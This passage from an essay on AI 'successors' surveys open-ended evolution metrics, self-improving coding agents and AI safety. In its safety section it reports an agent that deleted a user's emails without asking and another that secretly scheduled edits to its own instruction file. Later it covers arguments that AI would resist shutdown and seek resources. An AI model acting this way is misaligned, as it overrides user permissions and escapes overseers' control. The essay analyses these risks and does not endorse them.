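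If value is discovered rather than created, the aim is to be right about it, and expanding one's powers and interests is useful as a way of finding it. Joe Carlsmith's idea of a successor fits this view. Faggella, in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, reports that Carlsmith envisions a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI tools helping people to think more clearly and be truer to what is actually good. Such a civilisation wouldn't have to replace humanity or keep adding new values. Davidad also makes wisdom the test, but he thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power over time, and that this isn't necessarily bad. Agreeing that a successor should be wise therefore doesn't settle whether humans should remain in charge.

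The realist who wants expansion should reply that the aim is to realise what is good as well as to be right about it. A hermit who knew every truth about what is good but did nothing with it would not have made the world much better. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of good life, and a civilisation knows about all of them but lives only ten. It could still create the other 990, even though it has none left to discover. Creating them would realise new goods, so it wouldn't be a mere means to finding out what is good. Whether it would be better than creating more lives of the first ten kinds depends on whether variety matters for its own sake.

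Correctness needn't make everyone alike, either. Raz points out that the features that make a church an outstanding Byzantine one would make it a poor Gothic one. A Byzantine church and a Gothic church can still both be excellent, because each is good by the standards of its own kind. Perhaps all good AIs would be honest and kind in the same way, as Davidad's remark implies, but have very different arts and friendships.

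How long a wise successor should keep expanding would then depend on how many kinds of good life it found to be possible. It could stop after creating them all if there were only a thousand, but might never have to stop if there were endlessly many, as there are theorems in mathematics.

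## Measuring open-ended evolution

The philosophical question of whether the kinds of good life run out has a more practical version in artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike systems, mostly in software. Simulated organisms often evolve quickly for a while and then stop changing much, whereas life on Earth seems to have kept producing new forms for more than 3.5 billion years. To find out why, researchers need a way to tell whether a system is still producing anything new.

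Researchers have no agreed definition of open-endedness. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (2016) gives a rough one, "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". Researchers disagree mainly about what counts as new, so a successor could do well by one measure and badly by another.

### Evolutionary activity

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) started from the idea that useful innovations tend to last. They attached a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a gene, a genotype or a family of species. In the simplest version, the counter records the component's age. If a simulation contains three genotypes aged 10, 4 and 1, its diversity is 3, its total activity is 15 and its mean activity is 5.

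Useless things can also last by luck. To account for this, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, ran a "neutral shadow" beside their simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but chance decides which organisms reproduce, so any genotype that lasts there does so by luck. If hardly any genotypes in the shadow survive for more than 50 steps, one that reaches 60 in the real run has probably survived because it was useful. Another statistic, new activity, counts only components that have just passed this threshold, so it stays above zero only while new, apparently useful components keep emerging.

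Bedau and colleagues then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in the last class it grows without limit because the number of components does.

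They tested Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo's activity stayed bounded, while the activity of families in the fossil record kept growing over roughly the past 540 million years. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, also did not reach the top class.

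The fossil result is less secure than the one for Echo, because nobody can run a shadow of the Earth. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family that left fossils was fairly well adapted. Younger rocks also tend to preserve more, which can make recent life look more diverse by comparison. No finite record can show that a quantity has no upper limit. Successor D doubled its range for nine centuries and then stopped, and its growth would have looked unbounded throughout those centuries.

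We could apply the statistics to a successor by counting its arts and institutions. Its shadow would be a civilisation that took up and dropped practices at the same times as the successor but chose them at random. Comparing the two would separate fads from practices the successor kept for a reason. But the reason might not be a good one, since addictive games and pointless paperwork also last. The result also depends on which components we count. Bedau and colleagues admit that one system can fall into different classes depending on whether we look at genes or at bodies.

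Counting age can also give a high score to a successor that barely changes. If a successor kept 999 practices forever and replaced one other every century, its diversity would never exceed 1,000, but its total activity would rise without limit because the 999 would keep getting older. Bedau and colleagues noticed that total activity could grow in this way, though they had never found it in a system that had run long enough and been properly compared with a neutral model.

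### The MODES toolbox

In 2019 Emily Dolson and colleagues published MODES, short for "Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems". It separately measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes these measures as estimates of how much evolutionary "space" a system has available. To screen out noise, MODES counts an organism only if it still has descendants some time later.

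A revival counts as change but not as novelty. Suppose a successor's main arts are opera and jazz in one survey, opera and field music in the next, and opera and jazz again in the third. The return of jazz is a change because jazz was missing from the second survey, but it isn't novel because jazz appeared in the first. A civilisation that kept reviving the same few fashions in turn could keep changing for as long as it lasted without producing anything novel after the first round.

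Researchers can measure complexity by counting the parts of a genome that an organism would be worse off without, which excludes useless padding. They measure ecology by the entropy of the population, which is high when many kinds are about equally common. Four equally common kinds score 2 bits. If one kind makes up 97 per cent of the population and the other three 1 per cent each, the score is 0.24 bits. The ecology measure therefore reflects much of what a defender of diverse values wants, although unlike Weitzman's measure it doesn't account for how different the kinds are from one another.

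*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) followed a line of digital organisms and found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely connected. This is some evidence that one can increase without the others. So one successor might keep inventing simple pastimes while another made a single art more and more intricate, and the expansion criterion doesn't tell us which is doing better.

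Researchers have applied the MODES toolbox to ecologies and to major evolutionary transitions, according to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025). *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls the toolbox ambitious but limited to specific systems. Applying it to a civilisation would be hard, since it isn't obvious what counts as a descendant of a cultural work such as a symphony.

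A more general difficulty is that somebody has to decide in advance what to count. Any model of how an open-ended system behaves will sooner or later stop fitting it, according to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, and a measure built on that model will then fail too. An observer tracking only our ancestors' genes would have missed most of what mattered about language. Fixed lists of goods have the same problem, because they are also decided in advance.

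### Running for longer than an isolated system could

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) avoid most of these choices by asking whether a system repeats itself. A system of 3 bits, such as a row of three lights that are each on or off, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If the system is deterministic, each state always leads to the same next state, and if it is isolated, nothing outside can interfere. After eight steps it has been in nine states, counting the first, so at least one state must have occurred twice. From then on it repeats the same loop forever. An isolated deterministic system of *w* bits must likewise repeat within 2^*w* steps.

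On this definition, a system is therefore unbounded if it runs for longer than that without falling into a loop. Only part of a larger system can do this, because something outside has to disturb it. Our three lights might be wired to other lights that sometimes change the rule they follow. They still have only eight states, and each will come back, but the order can keep varying.

Adams and colleagues add a second condition, innovation, which requires a sequence of states that no fixed rule could have produced in isolation. If the state on-on-off leads to off-on-on at one moment and to on-off-on later, no single rule could produce both steps. The condition excludes systems that follow one rule throughout and seem inventive only because they keep receiving complicated signals from outside.

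The experiments used rows of three to seven cells that started with one of 256 simple rules and could switch to others. In one version, the new rule depended on both the cells and a second row that served as their surroundings. In another, it depended only on the surroundings, and in a third, the rule changed at random. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions. For the first version, it covers runs in which the surroundings were as large as the row.

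| What changes the rule | 3 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| The cells and their surroundings | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| The surroundings alone | 42.47 | 0.7 |
| Chance | 7.42 | 0.00047 |

The last two versions produced no open-ended runs with eight cells. In the first version, larger surroundings made open-ended runs more common. When the surroundings were two and a half times the size of the row, 28 per cent of runs with three cells and 5 per cent of runs with seven were open-ended. Adams and colleagues conclude that systems whose rules depend on their own state are the best candidates for remaining open-ended as they grow. Life may be such a system, since genes make proteins that switch genes on and off.

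These are odd systems to call open-ended, though. A three-cell row that passes the test goes through its eight possible states in an order that no ordinary row could, but it never gains a ninth state. The expansion criterion requires new powers and values, and a successor could satisfy this definition for a long time by rearranging the values it already had.

The test is also impossible to run on anything large. An isolated system of only 100 bits, taking a billion steps a second, could run for 40 trillion years without repeating, and even a counter that adds one at each step would take that long. We would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing no repetition in a successor. For large systems, Adams and colleagues suggest counting how often the rules change, which tracked the time before repetition quite closely in their small models. But this measure counts random changes as innovation,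 so a government that rewrote its laws at random every day would score very high.

### The limit set by a finite universe

The same reasoning limits everything a successor could do. In the version where the cells affect their own rule, a row of three cells and its three-cell surroundings contain 14 bits: three for the row, three for the surroundings and eight for the rule. The row can go more than 8 steps without repeating, but the whole arrangement is isolated, so it must repeat within 2^14, or 16,384, steps. Larger surroundings delay the repetition but don't prevent it.

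If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as it now seems to, only a finite region is within anyone's reach. By a common estimate, such a region can hold at most about 10^122 bits, so it has at most about 2^(10^122) possible states. If physics involves chance, the states might not recur in a fixed order, but there would be no more of them. So if two kinds of value can't differ without some physical difference, only a finite number of kinds could ever exist. A successor would run out of usable energy long before it had tried them all.

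No successor could then meet the expansion criterion forever. Successors A and C, which never stopped adding kinds of value, are impossible in such a universe. Faggella hopes that a successor might escape into other dimensions, which would remove the limit, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

A defender could reasonably say that "keep expanding" means expanding for a very long time, or for as long as physics allows. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* similarly calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because the range of possible organisms is so large. But on that reading, the size of a successor's range and how fast it grows matter again. Successor A overtakes D only after 5,111 centuries. If the universe allowed them only 5,000, D would have the wider range throughout, and A would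 gain no advantage from having no ceiling on its growth.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman's theory concerns what a system could produce next rather than everything it could ever produce. In *Investigations* (2000), he defined the adjacent possible in chemistry as the molecules that don't yet exist but are "one reaction step away" from those that do (quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). Each new molecule brings others within reach. The same idea applies to technology, since nobody could have built a bicycle before there were wheels, but once bicycles existed, a bicycle pump was an obvious next step.

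*The TAP equation* (2022) analyses a simple model of this process, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

*M*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *μ*) + Σ<sub>*i* ≥ 2</sub> *α*<sub>*i*</sub> C(*M*<sub>*t*</sub>, *i*)

Here *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of things that exist at time *t*, and *μ* is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(*M*<sub>*t*</sub>, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the things, and *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fraction of those combinations that yield something new. *Biocosmology* (2022) gives larger combinations less weight because they are presumably harder to find and test.

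Ten items give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the number of items more than quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose that no items disappear, that new items come only from pairs, and that one pair in 45 yields a new item at each step. Ten items then become 11 after one step, about 18 after five, about 70 after ten and more than 5 million after fifteen. Judging a successor by the first five steps would badly underestimate it.

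*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) reports that the equation roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, since many equations produce slow growth followed by an explosion. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that if time runs continuously instead of in steps, the equation predicts that the number of things becomes infinite within a finite time. A finite universe would stop the growth before then, and some versions of the model avoid the infinity by letting old things lose their influence.

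The equation predicts how many things there will be, but not which ones. New poisons count as much as new medicines, so a successor could score very highly by combining everything with everything else.

### Kauffman's claim about machines

Kauffman's August 2026 interview with Faggella is titled "Why Open-Ended Evolution Has Never Happened in a Machine". His case rests on the contrast between cells, which build themselves, and computers, which move symbols, and also on new uses for old parts. He explains the second point in an April 2026 interview, *Emergence Is Not Engineering*.

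Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder. Water got into the lungs of certain fish, and the ratio of air to water in them let the fish sense whether they were floating or sinking, so an organ for breathing gained a second use. He argues that nobody could have deduced the second use from the first, just as nobody can deduce that an engine block cracks coconuts from knowing that it makes a good paperweight. We also can't list all the uses of a thing in advance. Physicists normally begin with a fixed set of variables and work out how they change, but evolution keeps changing which variables matter. He concludes that no law determines the course of evolution, and that AI can't invent or predict the new variables.

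Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, apply this to current AI systems, which they consider somewhat unpredictable but not "unprestatable". On this view, people may fail to guess what such a system will produce, but they could have stated beforehand how its space of possibilities might change.

We could in principle list every state of a computer's memory, but we could do the same for a finite region of the universe, so the argument can't rest on that alone. It has to be about uses, and programs can find new uses for things too. In Tierra, short programs appeared that couldn't copy themselves and instead ran their neighbours' copying instructions. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, hadn't written these parasites. They put an existing part to a new use, much as the fish did, though one such discovery doesn't make a process open-ended.

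Evolution seems to have kept going in some simulations. *Creativity in Evolution* describes artificial systems in which new, successful individuals continually appear. *Diversity Evolution* cites a paper in which Alastair Channon used activity statistics to classify evolution in Geb, a world of competing simulated agents, as unbounded. Adams and colleagues also found unbounded evolution, by their own definition, in small models.

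Geb is the best of these counterexamples, because the eight-note music box sets too low a standard. But Channon's result shows only that useful innovations kept accumulating during his observations, which falls short of the endless new functions Kauffman has in mind. In Kauffman's favor, O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, an older essay, points out that decades of work on evolutionary algorithms had produced nothing like nature's inventiveness. That record is much stronger evidence that such algorithms have never matched nature than that they can't. Kauffman's claim is false if open-ended evolution means a top score on the activity statistics, but defensible if it means what the biosphere does.

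His argument is also weaker against an AI that can act in the world. A program connected to a chemistry laboratory could make new molecules whose uses nobody had written into it. Szathmáry evidently thinks such evolution is possible, since he described his worry about AI's evolvability in a paper with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels.

### Usefulness and valuing

None of these measures requires anyone to value anything. The definition of Adams and colleagues applies to rows of cells, and the equation for the adjacent possible applies to both molecules and songs. A newer measure, in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026), tracks how differently the parts of a simulated world behave over shorter and longer periods, and would work just as well in a world without minds. None of these definitions includes an observer either, though some researchers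 define open-endedness by what an observer can learn and apply that definition to current AI systems.

Activity statistics and MODES come closest to measuring valuing, because both try to screen out whatever survives by luck. What remains has usually been good for something, if only its own survival. Kauffman similarly argues that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make heart sounds, because pumping sustains the organism. A heart can therefore work well or badly, and a change can be good for the animal. But the proteins that let a virus enter a cell have a function in much the same sense, even though the virus presumably doesn't care whether they work.

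We could make the measure reflect what beings value by choosing which components to count. If we count a paperclip maximiser's drills, alloys and mining methods, it might show unbounded activity for millions of years, because it would keep each invention that helped it make paperclips. But its score would be at most 1, however long it ran, if we counted only the things that some being values for their own sake.

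## Open-endedness defined by what an observer can learn

Some AI researchers judge whether a system is still producing anything new by whether it keeps surprising someone who is trying to learn from it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) makes this idea precise. It quotes the researcher Lisa Soros as saying that people watching an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

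### Novelty and learnability

Suppose a system produces a sequence of items, such as songs, theorems or aircraft designs. After seeing the first *t* items, an observer predicts a later one, item *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures the prediction's error, and E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is the average loss over any randomness in the items.

The items are novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ for which

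E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

They are learnable if, for every *T* and any two earlier points *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

The system is open-ended for an observer if two conditions hold. First, if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be items to come that are harder to predict, though each item needn't be harder than the one before. Second, the more the observer sees, the easier any given future item becomes to predict.

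For example, a physics student who has read a laboratory's first 100 papers might predict paper 200 with a loss of 5 and paper 300 with a loss of 8. The rise from 5 to 8 fits novelty. If the student reads 50 more papers and the losses fall to 3 and 6, that drop fits learnability. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example of a student who knows only Newton's mechanics and finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even more surprising.

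### Three imagined successors

One successor prints patterns of black and white dots at random. If the two colours are equally likely and an observer predicts each dot from the share of black dots so far, the average squared error after *t* dots is 0.25 × (1 + 1/*t*). This is 0.275 after ten dots and 0.2525 after a hundred, so the patterns are learnable, though there is very little to learn. But the error is the same for the next dot as for one a million places later, so the patterns fail the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues conclude the same about a television that shows only static. They add that a television which keeps switching to arbitrary new channels would be novel but not learnable, because seeing the old channels doesn't help an observer predict the next one.

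Another successor perfects a single state of bliss. It may surprise and teach observers while it works out how to do this, but afterwards every day is the same. An observer who has understood this predicts the rest perfectly, so the loss stays at zero, whereas novelty requires it to rise and learnability requires it to fall. Hughes and colleagues would call such a system "finitely" open-ended if it met both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an AI agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

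A system with one fixed goal can still be unpredictable. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones. A paperclip maximiser's mining methods could likewise meet both conditions for a very long time, so this definition, like the activity statistics, doesn't show whether a system has any new values.

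The last successor has a culture that keeps producing new forms that others can learn from. Someone who had studied five centuries of its field music would follow the sixth century's better than a newcomer would, but couldn't have predicted the tenth century's. This culture meets both conditions as long as it continues this way. It would still meet them if it abandoned each form when it invented the next, like the town that drops its only game every year, so meeting them isn't enough to satisfy the expansion criterion.

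The definition also admits some systems it was presumably meant to exclude. Suppose a successor does nothing but keep a counter, adding or subtracting 1 each day on a coin toss. The best forecast of any future value is today's value, and the average squared error equals the number of days ahead. Later values are therefore always harder to predict, and each value gets easier to predict as its day approaches. The counter meets both conditions, although an observer learns nothing from it except its latest value. We could exclude it by requiring forecasts a fixed number of days ahead to improve as the observer studies the system. But a culture that was changing faster and faster might fail that test too, because more would happen in the same number of days.

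### The choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, a human student and a superintelligent alien watching a system that designs aircraft. The mouse can't predict the designs or learn from them, and the alien understands them but finds nothing new. The system is open-ended only for the student, who is surprised by the designs and can learn from them.

The same thing happens in Go. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version of the program AlphaZero by its chances against that strategy, would never find a version novel. An average player would be surprised early in the program's training but would later stop learning from it, because its play had become too strange to imitate.

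Humans observing a far more capable successor would probably end up like the average player, or even the mouse. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system stops being open-ended for humans once they can no longer understand it. They give priority to human observers because they want AI to be useful and safe for people. This makes sense for a tool, but it has odd results for a successor. A successor that slowed its culture down so that humans could keep learning from it could be worthy, while one that let its own inhabitants discover things faster would not be. And if humanity died out, no successor could remain open-ended for human observers.

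We could instead choose an observer as able as the successor. The successor's culture could then remain open-ended long after humans could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to observe itself, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. A more capable observer fits Faggella's hopes better, but people deciding whether to hand over the future couldn't check its judgment. They would have to trust the successor, or another AI of similar ability, to tell them whether the successor's culture was still producing something worth learning.

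Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. But this method eventually predicts almost perfectly the output of any fixed program that runs without randomness or outside input. If humanity's successor were such a program, an observer using this method would eventually find almost nothing new in it, however rich its culture seemed to its inhabitants.

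Memory also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who read ever harder Wikipedia articles would eventually start forgetting the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues think human technology remains open-ended for humans because we compress what we know into forms our collective memory can hold. A successor that taught well could therefore remain open-ended for humans longer than an equally inventive one that explained nothing.

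### Defining "interesting" without assuming values

Value doesn't appear in the inequalities, but the loss depends on what the observer cares about. Hughes and colleagues say that the interesting parts of an item are the features the observer decides are useful to learn about. In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and studies its method. A typographer might do the reverse, and find a brilliant laboratory's papers dull because they all look alike. An observer who collected methods of torture could find an inventive tyranny open-ended, so this definition excludes new evils no better than other measures of novelty do.

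One way to avoid assuming values is to call a task interesting whenever a learner is making progress on it. Researchers have trained AI agents this way by having them practise the tasks on which their success rate is changing fastest. But an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different ways.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, meaning roughly worthwhile and new. They tested it in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring variations (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks too hard for the agent. OMNI multiplied the weight of any task the language model labelled boring by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practised it.

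| How the agent chose what to practise | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The model's judgements worked almost as well as the researchers' own labels of which tasks were interesting. This shows that the model's judgements largely matched the researchers', but not that "interesting" can be defined without values. The method works because people's writing is full of judgements about what is worth doing.

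*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) presents a later system that can also invent its own tasks. A language model proposes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and writes code for a simulated world in which a robot can attempt it. The system also compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it unless a model judges it interesting, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. The archive supplies the examples for later proposals, so these judgments affect everything the system goes on to invent.

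That taste only roughly matches people's. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with those of people who had studied college mathematics and of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but their ratings largely failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion and matched people's reasons only weakly. The missing spread could matter a lot for a successor, because if new values often start when a few people like a variation that others ignore, as Raz thinks, a judge with average tastes might discard them. Such a judge might also be no use for evaluating field music, since nobody has written about it.

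Zhang and Lehman's team expected problems if a system trained itself to raise the judge's scores. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so the system would learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rated as interesting. The team proposed correcting the judge with human feedback. *TerraLingua* (2026) keeps judges whose scores steer a system separate from judges that only observe it. This separation would make a successor's record of novelty more believable, but someone would still have to choose the judge's criteria.

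### What current systems have produced

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that typical language models were not open-ended on their own. The models learned from a fixed dataset, so an observer who could model that data would eventually find nothing new in their output. Hughes and colleagues thought a model might become open-ended if it could keep recombining ideas and had an external way to check which were valid. Several systems now work roughly like this.

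The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

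After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did worse without an archive, and also when the original agent made all the changes. One reason to keep weak agents is that they can have strong descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

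The machine's inventions included a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best answer. Programmers can easily learn from these, but would have found them fairly easy to predict. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents also stayed fixed throughout, and the only aim of every change was to write better code.

The successor system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes one of these limits by letting an agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. After 100 rounds, the agent's score at predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 0.710, and its score at designing rewards for training a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the original agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel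 Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences between these scores and the hyperagent's were not statistically significant.

Hyperagents that had learned to improve themselves on these tasks were also good at producing agents to grade olympiad mathematics. But the researchers say they haven't shown unbounded improvement, since the tasks, the language models and the tests all stayed fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its evolution with a measure based on whole lines of descent. In effect, it selects for evolvability, the trait that Szathmáry thinks would make AI dangerous.

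AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, evolves programs that solve a given problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used structures it had found to strengthen results about how hard some optimisation problems are to solve even approximately.

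People still did much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If mathematicians keep finding the results surprising and instructive, some of the credit belongs to the people who choose the problems.

A system can also repeat itself while its scores rise. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was adjusting numerical settings, and only some of the improvements came from new algorithmic structure. An observer who saw only the scores would have missed this and might have mistaken fine-tuning for invention.

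The AI mathematics of 2026 is much stronger evidence of novelty. AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and experts could then study and understand the proofs. How surprising a proof is depends on the loss. Many mathematicians may have expected a conjecture to be true without having any idea how to prove it, so for them the novelty was in the method.

Understanding a proof afterwards is a good sign of learnability, but the definition requires that studying today's proofs make later ones easier to predict. This is probably true of AI proofs for now, as it is of human ones. But if AI systems produced proofs faster than anyone could read them, mathematicians could fall behind even though each proof was understandable. Proof-checking software could still confirm that every proof was correct, but people would learn very little from that.

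### Unpredictability and safety

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asked whether people could control a creative system without losing what makes it useful. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty of control follows from the definition of open-endedness. If a system will always go on to produce items that are harder to predict from what we know today, we can't foresee everything it will do. A system for scientific research might make harmless discoveries for years and then find a way to make a dangerous pathogen.

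They also argue that a safety test can go out of date. Suppose we accept anything whose expected harm is below some threshold. A system's output may pass this year but fail in ten years, so passing now doesn't show that the system will stay safe.

The argument from novelty is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the features that the loss measures. If the loss measures melodies, novelty makes future melodies hard to predict, which is no reason to fear them. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to predict a successor's art and still have good reason to expect that the successor won't kill them. Sheth and colleagues partly accept this, saying that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment.

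One of their examples also has little to do with novelty. An AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails because its memory had dropped an instruction to ask first. A better example is an OpenClaw agent that reportedly set up a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that guided its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and better tests could presumably make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive. But there is a conflict once people can no longer understand what a system makes. Hughes and colleagues point out that people then can't give the system informed guidance, and think we shouldn't be trying to build such a system.

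We could try to keep some of a successor's values fixed while letting the rest change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring self-improving systems with an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. In a successor, this part could enforce the few fixed standards we need in order to condemn practices such as bear-baiting.

Testing is also less useful for a successor than for a tool. People can retest a tool every year and switch it off if it fails, but after a handover they may no longer be able to do either. They would be relying on a test of the values the successor had before it began to develop new ones. The better the successor met the expansion criterion, the less people could learn from that test about its later values.

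## Whether expanding powers becomes accumulating resources

People can make a fair guess about what a successor will do with resources, even if they may be unable to foresee what it will come to value. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and fewer rivals. If nearly every AI with a goal would therefore try to expand its powers, even a paperclip maximiser would do what the expansion criterion requires, and meeting the criterion is not evidence of a successor's worth.

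### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. Suppose a machine's only goal is to win at chess. If someone switched it off, it would win no more games, so it has a reason to resist. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them, perhaps from people who need them for something else. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

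The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that certain means raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list contains survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The last three are powers, which supports the charge, but keeping one's goals counts against it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if the goal changed. So Bostrom's thesis predicts that most agents will expand their powers and keep their values, whereas under the expansion criterion a successor should expand the range of both. The charge therefore applies only to the half of the criterion that concerns powers.

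Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the prediction that an AI will preserve its goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Someone who loses interest in marathons, for example, isn't irrational for skipping training. This may show that changing one's goals is not irrational, but an AI that chose every action by how many paperclips it expected the action to produce would still avoid changing its goal.

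### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and moves between them by acting. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and the agent picks whichever actions bring the greatest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A state gives the agent power if, averaged over many possible goals, the best total it can reach from there is high:

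power of *s* = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the best total reward attainable from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The weight of a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now, is *γ*, which is between 0 and 1. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the agent can move to a new state and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If it can reach only one state, its power is 1/2. If it can choose the best of three, its power is 3/4, because three random points divide the range into four parts of equal average length, and three of those parts lie below the highest point. With *n* states, its power is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

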